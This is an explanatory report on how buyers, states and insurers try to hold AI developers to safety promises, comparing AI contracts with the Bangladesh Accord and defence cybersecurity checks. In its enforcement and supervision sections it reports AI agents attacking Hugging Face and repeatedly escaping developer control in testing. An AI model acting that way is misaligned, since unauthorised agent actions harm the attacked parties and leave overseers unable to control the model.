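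But she dismissed Delta's claim that CrowdStrike had tricked it into signing the contract. She also rejected Delta's objections to the economic loss rule, which generally stops a party from using the law of civil wrongs to recover losses that its contract deals with. She reasoned that two sophisticated companies could have written an exception if they wanted one.

Transportation Today describes the ruling as a defeat for Delta, while Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasises that much of the case survived. The surviving gross negligence claim matters most for the cap, but Ellerbe decided only that Delta's allegations could support a claim if they were true.

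In its June 2026 quarterly filing, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence, more than 19 months after Delta sued. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta, blaming the airline's negligence for the length of the disruption. The security specialist Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that caps of this kind tend to leave the customer with a "nominal victory" that costs more than it brings in.

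The outage has still been expensive for CrowdStrike. Its expenses, after insurance, were $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. Another $18.1 million in the three months to April 2026 brought the total to about $196 million. The company expected legal and professional fees to be a large part of its expenses. It describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurers are covering all of them. Passengers sued CrowdStrike directly and lost, and an appeals court upheld that result in May 2026.

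Within a week of the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release updates in stages and give customers more control over them. Delta sued three months later. The prospect of claims may have made CrowdStrike act faster, but public embarrassment and the risk of losing customers would have been reason enough.

How easily an AI customer could repeat Delta's argument depends on the supplier. OpenAI's May 2025 terms exempt gross negligence from the liability cap. Anthropic's do not, so its customers would have to persuade a court or arbitrator that the law overrides the contract.

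### Who is enforcing now

Public authorities are doing far more than customers to hold AI developers to their safety claims. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days (reported by Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

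California is seeking a court order changing how OpenAI works, the return of money and profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled users. OpenAI cannot predict how much it would owe, and no liability cap in its customer contracts limits the amount.

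The state also learned things that a customer could not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Even so, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. A hospital with an ordinary audit clause would probably get less information.

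Other authorities have moved against developers too:

- Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages, on grounds that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026).
- Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harms from ChatGPT, Tech Policy Press reported.
- The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios, Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

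Private plaintiffs are mostly users or their families. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes one suit alleging that ChatGPT's defective design led to a young man's suicide. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

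Hugging Face has chosen to negotiate with OpenAI rather than sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted $100 million of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also asked for complete records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July.

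#### Whether deployers are asking for more protection

After Florida sued, a lawyer's article in the National Law Review advised companies throughout the AI supply chain to revisit their indemnification clauses, but it doesn't show that any deployer obtained a better indemnity. The state suits concern OpenAI's own chatbot and tests, so they give the software company behind the hospital's transcription tool only an indirect reason to worry.

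A model developer should worry more about cases against deployers. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that deployers can no longer plead that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, because published incidents have put them on notice. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a patient sued a hospital and its software supplier, neither could use that defence. The hospital would then want an indemnity from the supplier, and the supplier would want one from the model developer.

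So far, the legal pressure on developers has mostly come from outside their contracts. An order to change testing practices would protect customers whether or not they had negotiated protections, and might make them less inclined to negotiate.

### Laws that limit liability-shifting terms

Legislators could make terms like OpenAI's unenforceable. Those terms cap its liability at a year's fees and make customers cover claims about the customers' own products. Several laws and proposals partly do this.

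The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would apply product liability rules to AI developers, including for design defects, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, according to the National Law Review. As introduced, it would also bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability under the bill. A software company facing a claim over a defective model could then seek more than a year's fees from the developer.

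The European Parliament proposed something similar in 2023. Its version of the AI Act would have released small companies from unfair terms imposed by a larger supplier, but the final Act left this out. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, does contain such a rule, but only for obligations about data. Under it, a business cannot impose a take-it-or-leave-it term that excludes its liability for gross negligence. The rule would help if a supplier misused the hospital's recordings, but probably not if the model garbled a drug name.

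The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, companies cannot use disclaimers or other contract terms to escape liability to an injured person, such as a patient. Businesses generally remain free to decide among themselves who finally bears the cost.

California has an older rule that could matter more, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms choose California law. Section 1668 of its Civil Code voids contracts that excuse a party's own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this also covers clauses that limit damages for wilful injury, so a developer that knowingly harmed a customer could not rely on its cap on damages. But the court left caps in place for ordinary breaches of contract, so the cap would probably still protect a developer that simply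 skipped a promised test.

### What one defect could cost

Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, each paying $2 million a year, and a faulty update costs each of them $10 million. Their losses total $100 billion. The amount the developer owes depends on how many customers win their claims and whether the liability cap is enforceable.

| | Every customer succeeds | One in five succeeds |
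|---|---|---|
| No cap | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Cap of one year's fees | $20 billion | $4 billion |

With the cap, the developer can never owe more than a year's fees from the customers it harmed, however severe the defect. This makes the developer more likely to be able to pay what it promised, but it also makes the promise less valuable to customers. Proof of gross negligence could move the developer from the bottom row of the table to the top row.

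The fees in this example are realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Anthropic has also shown that it can pay a large sum by settling authors' claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

However, developers have promised much of their revenue to others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $52 billion a year. If a developer in that position lost customers after a serious defect, its income would fall while most of its bills stayed the same. Customers with claims might have to compete for payment with the cloud companies that supply its computers.

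A leading developer could probably pay a $4 billion bill, and might manage $20 billion if investors would lend or contribute the money. Only a company like Google's parent, Alphabet, which has earned about $100 billion or more in annual profit since 2024, could consider paying $100 billion over time. A customer choosing between similar warranties therefore has reason to prefer Google's, other things being equal. A small deployer that resells the model may have almost no money to pay a claim.

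Insurance would pay for little of this. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 7.5% of the smallest bill in the table.

#### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more nervous about AI in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After such a fall, a developer that relies on investors to cover its costs would have to pay more to raise money.

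No leading developer is known to have missed a payment as a result, but this was a mild test because customers kept buying while share prices fell, and warranty claims did not surge. A defect that harmed thousands of businesses could drive away investors and customers and bring in claims during the same few months. In the mortgage crash, lenders lost their funding just as the repurchase demands arrived.

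### What insurers check

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

AI exclusions in insurance policies could lead customers to demand more from their suppliers. If a hospital's ordinary policy excludes AI, the hospital bears the loss when the software garbles a drug name, so it may push harder for an indemnity than it would if the policy covered the loss. But a similar exclusion in a small software company's own policy leaves the company with less money to honour any indemnity it gives.

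Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A supplier can promise its customers a maximum error rate, and the insurer pays if the system exceeds it. The Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 that can pay when an AI tool becomes much less accurate than it was in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to certification under its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

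These insurers have reason to check more than most buyers do. An insurer that covers 100 hospitals can spread the cost of one test across all of them, charge more when the result is poor, and refuse to renew. It also prefers outcomes it can measure, such as an error rate, for the same reason buyers should.

Insurers' checks usually cover a particular tool or agent, so they may provide no evidence of whether the model's developer followed its safety framework. A company that sells both the certificate and the insurance earns money by approving customers, although it also loses money if it approves too many bad ones. Although the bond insurer MBIA had a strong incentive to check the mortgages it guaranteed, about half of them turned out to be defective.

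Insurance can also weaken the deterrent effect of the payments it covers. CrowdStrike's insurers are paying for all its customer settlements, so the settlements will make the company more careful only if its premiums rise or its insurers demand changes. CrowdStrike also offers some customers a limited warranty against security breaches, and has insurance to cover claims under it. It reports no material costs from its warranties and indemnities, which could mean that the product works well or that customers seldom meet the conditions for a claim.

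A defect in a widely used model is especially hard to insure because many customers would claim at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. Insurers are therefore likely to limit their cover for such defects, even though these would put the most strain on a developer's ability to pay.

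### How enforcement could weaken under pressure

A customer that cannot easily leave may decide not to complain. Delta was still using CrowdStrike's software in 2025, while accusing the company in court of gross negligence. CrowdStrike's customers often commit well in advance. In April 2026 the company expected to book within three years 94% of the revenue it had under contract, just over half of it in the first year. CrowdStrike later raised its forecast for the year. A supplier with years of signed contracts has time to recover from a mistake before many customers can leave, though CrowdStrike's customers may have stayed because they liked the product.

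AI customers can become dependent in the same way. Suppose the hospital could claim $200,000 for a broken promise, but replacing the transcription tool would cost $600,000 in new software and training. If it feared that a claim would damage the relationship, it would probably accept a discount and say nothing. Freddie Mac similarly held back repurchase demands to keep large lenders' business.

Developers can also leave an agreement or change it. A developer that dislikes an audit clause can refuse to renew the agreement, or offer its newest model only on terms without the clause. A signed order form protects OpenAI's customers from most changes to its standard terms, but only until the form expires. A developer short of money might also discard old model versions and test records, which customers would need to prove a breach. There is no public evidence that a major developer has done this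 to avoid claims.

A customer can normally enforce a contract only against the company that signed it, whereas Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Altman personally. If the group moved its valuable assets to another company, the contract could remain valid but the company that signed it might be unable to pay. A guarantee from the parent company would reduce that risk.

### Outside supervision as a condition of business

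In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed using customers' bargaining power differently. They would place an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company. The supervisor would have an employee's access and the authority to stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment. The companies would pay into a common fund so that none of them paid its own supervisor directly.

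The proposal has three steps. A company would first publish who holds these powers, how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. It would then sign a contract giving the supervisor the power to stop it, and customers, investors, insurers and cloud providers would support this step by making supervision a condition of doing business. The third step would be legislation.

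For a hospital, a supervisor's order to stop has an advantage over a warranty. A damages claim is worth little if the developer cannot pay, but an order to stop works before the harm occurs and doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay. The supervisor could also protect people outside the contract, whose losses customers have little reason to bargain over. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with access to the same records might have acted before the audit, although it could also have missed the significance.

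Rosenbacke and colleagues expect customers to want supervision because a hospital or bank can use AI faster if it can defend its decisions afterwards. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in that demand. They accept that buyers may not ask for supervision, in which case the first company to submit to it would bear the burden and gain nothing. To limit that risk, they propose that the power to stop training and releases take effect only after a set number of companies have signed.

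Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Customers could respond by refusing to buy, but a hospital that depends on the model might be unable to do so. The paper concludes that contracts will bind willing companies but that unwilling ones will require law. It points to the New York clearing house, a private association that examined its member banks and could expel those that did not pass, long before much of that work was done under statute. Expulsion was a serious threat to a bank that needed the other members. Customers would have comparable power over an AI developer only if enough of them refused to buy at the same time.

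## Other industries where buyers enforced safety on suppliers

The clearing house could threaten a member bank with expulsion because the other members acted together. Clothing brands that bought from factories in Bangladesh also acted together in 2013, when they agreed to stop buying from any factory that refused to fix its safety hazards. The American military, a far larger customer than any clothing brand, has spent years trying to find out whether its suppliers protect its data, but in July 2026 it suspended its main plan for checking.

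### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Brands had been paying for factory audits for years. Clean Clothes Campaign (2017), a labour rights group, points out that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected the factories involved in virtually every mass-fatality disaster in the country's garment industry, including Rana Plaza. Some campaigners had already asked brands for binding commitments. According to the group, Gap discussed an agreement in 2011 but decided in October 2012 to keep its own monitoring.

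Three weeks after the collapse, the first brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). It works like this:

1. Each brand lists all its suppliers in Bangladesh. Factories that make at least 65% of its goods there must accept inspections and carry out repairs. The rest get an initial inspection for serious dangers.
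2. A chief inspector, who cannot also work for a brand, union or factory, chooses the inspection staff. Brands and unions have equal seats on the committee that appoints the chief inspector, and it cannot interfere with inspections without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
3. The inspector reports to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publishes the report within six.
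4. The brands make the factory carry out repairs by a deadline. If it refuses, every signatory that buys from it must warn it and eventually stop buying.
5. The brands agree prices that let factories afford the repairs, or help in other ways such as loans. They also fund the inspections in proportion to how much they buy, up to $500,000 a year each.
6. A union that thinks a brand has broken these promises can complain to the committee, which has 21 days to decide. Either side can then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result.

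The last step addresses a weakness of ordinary warranties. A factory fire mainly harms workers, who have no contract with the brand, so the brand's own loss (L in the deterrence formula) may be small. The Accord gave the workers' unions a claim against the brand. A comparable AI agreement would let a patients' group take a hospital to arbitration for continuing to use a transcription tool that had failed inspection.

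### How much the factories repaired

Just over a year after the Bangladesh Accord was signed, more than 180 brands had joined and inspectors had completed more than 800 factory inspections, according to ISHN's *Bangladesh Accord has completed 800 inspections* (2014). But the Accord had published reports and repair plans for only 50 factories.

Repairs took much longer. In February 2016, the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* stated that factories had fixed, or reported fixing, more than half the defects in approved repair plans, but more than 1,000 factories were behind schedule. By October 2017, overall progress was about 80%, but only 120 of 1,699 factories had completed every repair from their first inspection, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain*. The count of finished factories understates progress because a factory with one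 defect left is counted as unfinished. Still, the Accord acknowledged that life-threatening dangers remained in too many factories.

Some of the Accord's published repair rates included repairs that no inspector had yet confirmed. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) counts only verified repairs, which covered 97,235 of 131,953 defects, or 74%.

The programme still exists under a successor agreement. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 defects as of June 2026. Inspectors had verified repairs to 81% of the defects, and factories reported fixing another 7%, which leaves roughly 19,000 that no one claims to have fixed. Inspectors have kept finding new defects, and the International Accord changed how it calculates the repair rate in January 2026, so comparing the rate with 2017 may understate progress.

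Anner credits the results to the Accord's binding terms, the unions' share of control and the duty to stop buying from unsafe factories. There is good evidence that buyers acting together improved safety, but the effect of each term is harder to isolate. NYU's Stern business school also found that safety had improved overall five years after the collapse, but it assessed the Accord alongside a second programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Clean Clothes Campaign contrasts factories under government inspection with the Accord's factories, which had completed 89% of their repairs by the time of its report. However, the Accord's factories may have had more money for repairs to begin with.

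NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the two buyers' programmes covered only about 63% of workers in Bangladesh's exporting factories. A factory that lost its Accord customers could look for other buyers, much as mortgage lenders could sell to Wall Street during the boom. The Accord was supposed to last five years, and brands and unions later agreed to hand the work to a national regulator once a credible one existed. Thirteen years after Rana Plaza, buyers' agreements still support the inspections, so the improvements may depend on brands continuing to take part.

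### Arbitration against the brands

The unions began arbitration against two brands in 2016, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They alleged that the brands had neither made factories fix hazards in time nor ensured that the factories could pay for the work. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* reports that one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

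One of them agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for supply-chain workers, according to IndustriALL. The repair money comes to at most about $13,300 per factory. The total of $2.3 million is slightly less than a large brand could owe in inspection fees over five years, so it was a modest penalty for a global company.

Both arbitration cases that unions brought against brands under the Bangladesh Accord settled, so the arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken its promises. The arbitrators also kept the brands' names confidential, according to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. This spared the brands most of the damage to their reputations. The unions relied on unpaid lawyers. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame, had welcomed the Accord but in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor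 Rights (Part II)* (2013) criticised the drafting of its arbitration clause.

Even so, the unions got a result in about two years, while the bond insurer MBIA took eleven. The unions also got money for repairs that could prevent deaths, whereas MBIA got compensation for past losses.

### Defence contractors that graded themselves

Thousands of companies hold sensitive but unclassified military information, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires them to protect it and report cyber incidents. They must meet 110 security requirements on matters such as who can log in and how the company encrypts data. For years, companies faced little checking and, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), only had to "self-promise."

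The promise was often untrue. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department later required contractors to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. When government assessors checked, they might find that a contractor's true score was 100 to 150 points lower than it had reported, according to an interview in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*. A contractor that claimed a perfect score would then have a true score between −40 and 10. These figures describe a pattern, not a measured average. In August 2026 contractors also questioned the accuracy of their own scores, even as those scores reached a record high, as Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

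#### False claims cases

A contractor that knowingly misstates its security risks the same triple damages as the mortgage lenders. The law behind them, the False Claims Act, also lets an insider sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The Justice Department has announced several settlements:

| Contractor | Settlement | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | 2022 |
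| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | 2025 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | 2025 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | 2025 |

MORSECORP had reported a score of 104. A consultant it hired calculated −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. The government could not easily check this process warranty, but people inside the company knew the facts. Rewarding insiders therefore raises q, though enforcement can still be slow. A former Aerojet employee sued in 2015, seven years before the settlement.

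#### Outside certification, and its suspension

The government's longer-term response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they could win work. In September 2025, the Federal Register (2025) published the rule that added CMMC to contracts. Self-assessment began that November, and outside assessment was due to follow a year later.

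On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the outside assessments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed high costs and a severe shortage of assessors, MeriTalk reported. As many as 70,000 contractors might have needed certification, but there were fewer than 100 assessment firms in late 2025, according to GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*. If certificates lasted three years, each of 100 firms would have had to do about 233 assessments a year, or nearly one every working day. Experts interviewed for Host's (2026) *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

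Contractors would also have had to pay for their own assessments. The Pentagon expected each one to cost $105,000 to $118,000, while the Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm as much as $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). For a small manufacturer that makes $50,000 a year in profit from military work, even a $110,000 assessment every three years would take 73% of that profit. The manufacturer might reasonably stop selling to the military, which would then lose a supplier without improving its security.

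The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of the responses came from companies that would have had to pay for certification. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, argues that self-assessment has already failed. The audits and settlements largely support this claim, but they don't show that certification was worth its price.

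In October the review's task force set out short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Outside certification was still on hold in early November. Until it returns, contractors assess themselves and the government checks some of them. Contracting officers have instructions to remove outside-assessment requirements from existing contracts, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. The security clause still applies, and contractors can still face false claims cases, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

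### The three records compared

| Feature | Bangladesh Accord | Defence cybersecurity in 2026 | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Inspectors independent of brands and factories | Mostly the supplier; the government checks some | Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's reviewers; in private deals, investors or insurers that organised a claim |
| How soon | More than 800 inspections in about a year | Self-assessment before a contract; an outside check may never happen | Before the crash, usually after default; Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now check some loans within weeks |
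| Who pays for checking | Brands, in proportion to their purchases | The supplier; the government for its own checks | Mainly the buyer |
| Whether results are shared | Published for each factory | Held in a government system | Mostly kept by the buyer or its inspectors |
| Whether the buyer can leave | Usually, because there are many factories | It can refuse a contract, but some suppliers are hard to replace | Yes, but Freddie Mac feared losing large lenders |

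The Accord's inspectors checked factories for hazards such as missing fire doors before a fire happened, while most mortgage buyers checked for fraud such as invented incomes only after the borrower had defaulted. Defence certification would also have come before the contract, but the government asked each supplier to pay for its own assessment, from a small group of assessors. Under the Accord, the brands paid for a single inspection that served all of a factory's customers.

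Sharing results also reduces duplicated work. A brand considering a new factory in Bangladesh can read the inspection report online. A lead defense contractor, by contrast, has to ask each subcontractor for its certificates and scores because it cannot see them in the government's system, according to JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here*.

### What AI buyers could copy

AI purchasing already has some of these features. The US government can test models without warning under its AI clause, so it can check them sooner than most mortgage buyers did. Outside evaluators such as METR examine some developers and publish their conclusions. But they usually need the developer's permission, and no fund paid for by customers gives inspectors a right to enter.

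Such a fund would be the easiest part of the Accord to copy because there are few leading developers. If 1,000 hospitals each paid $5,000 a year, they would have $5 million a year to inspect three or four companies instead of 1,700 factories. Each inspection would serve every customer, which would avoid the duplicated costs that helped to stop defence certification. Inspections would have to be frequent, though, because models change far more often than factory buildings.

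Publishing everything would be harder for AI models than for factories. A report of a locked fire exit gives a rival factory nothing to copy, but detailed tests of an AI model could show attackers where it is weak or help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. Inspectors could instead publish whether the developer passed each agreed test, when they ran it and whether the developer has fixed earlier failures. They could show the full evidence to an arbitrator if a customer made a claim.

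AI customers would find the joint duty to stop buying the hardest part to copy. A brand could drop one Bangladeshi factory and move its order to another, while the factory might lose several large customers at once. In AI, by contrast, a few developers supply thousands of buyers. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each pay $40,000 a year for transcription, all of that money reaches one developer, and switching would cost each hospital $600,000. Together they would spend $600 million to deprive the developer of $40 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose less than 0.1% of it. The hospitals would also have only two or three other developers to choose from, and if those failed inspection too, they might have no acceptable supplier.

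Larger groups of customers could apply more pressure, but competition law might restrict an agreement to boycott a supplier. The hospitals could make a narrower agreement to refuse a new version of the model until it passed inspection and use the old one in the meantime. This would cost them less than a boycott because they wouldn't have to replace their software. The developer would have a reason to pass quickly if it wanted to retire the old version, but the contract would need to oblige it to keep that version running.

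AI buyers have no real equivalent of the unions' right to bring cases against brands. Patients harmed by a faulty transcription tool are scattered, may not know that a hospital used AI, and may have no organisation ready to negotiate for them. Public bodies could give patients' groups such a right in their purchasing agreements. Hospitals would be reluctant to accept it voluntarily, because it would expose them to claims for using a model they could not easily replace.

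Rewards for insiders are easier to transfer to AI contracts. An engineer who knows that a developer skipped a promised test can already bring a false claims case if the developer knowingly lied about the test to get paid by the US government. A private contract could require the developer to protect staff who report a breach to an independent inspector, and could fund a reward from the customers' pooled fees. These terms would help most with process warranties.
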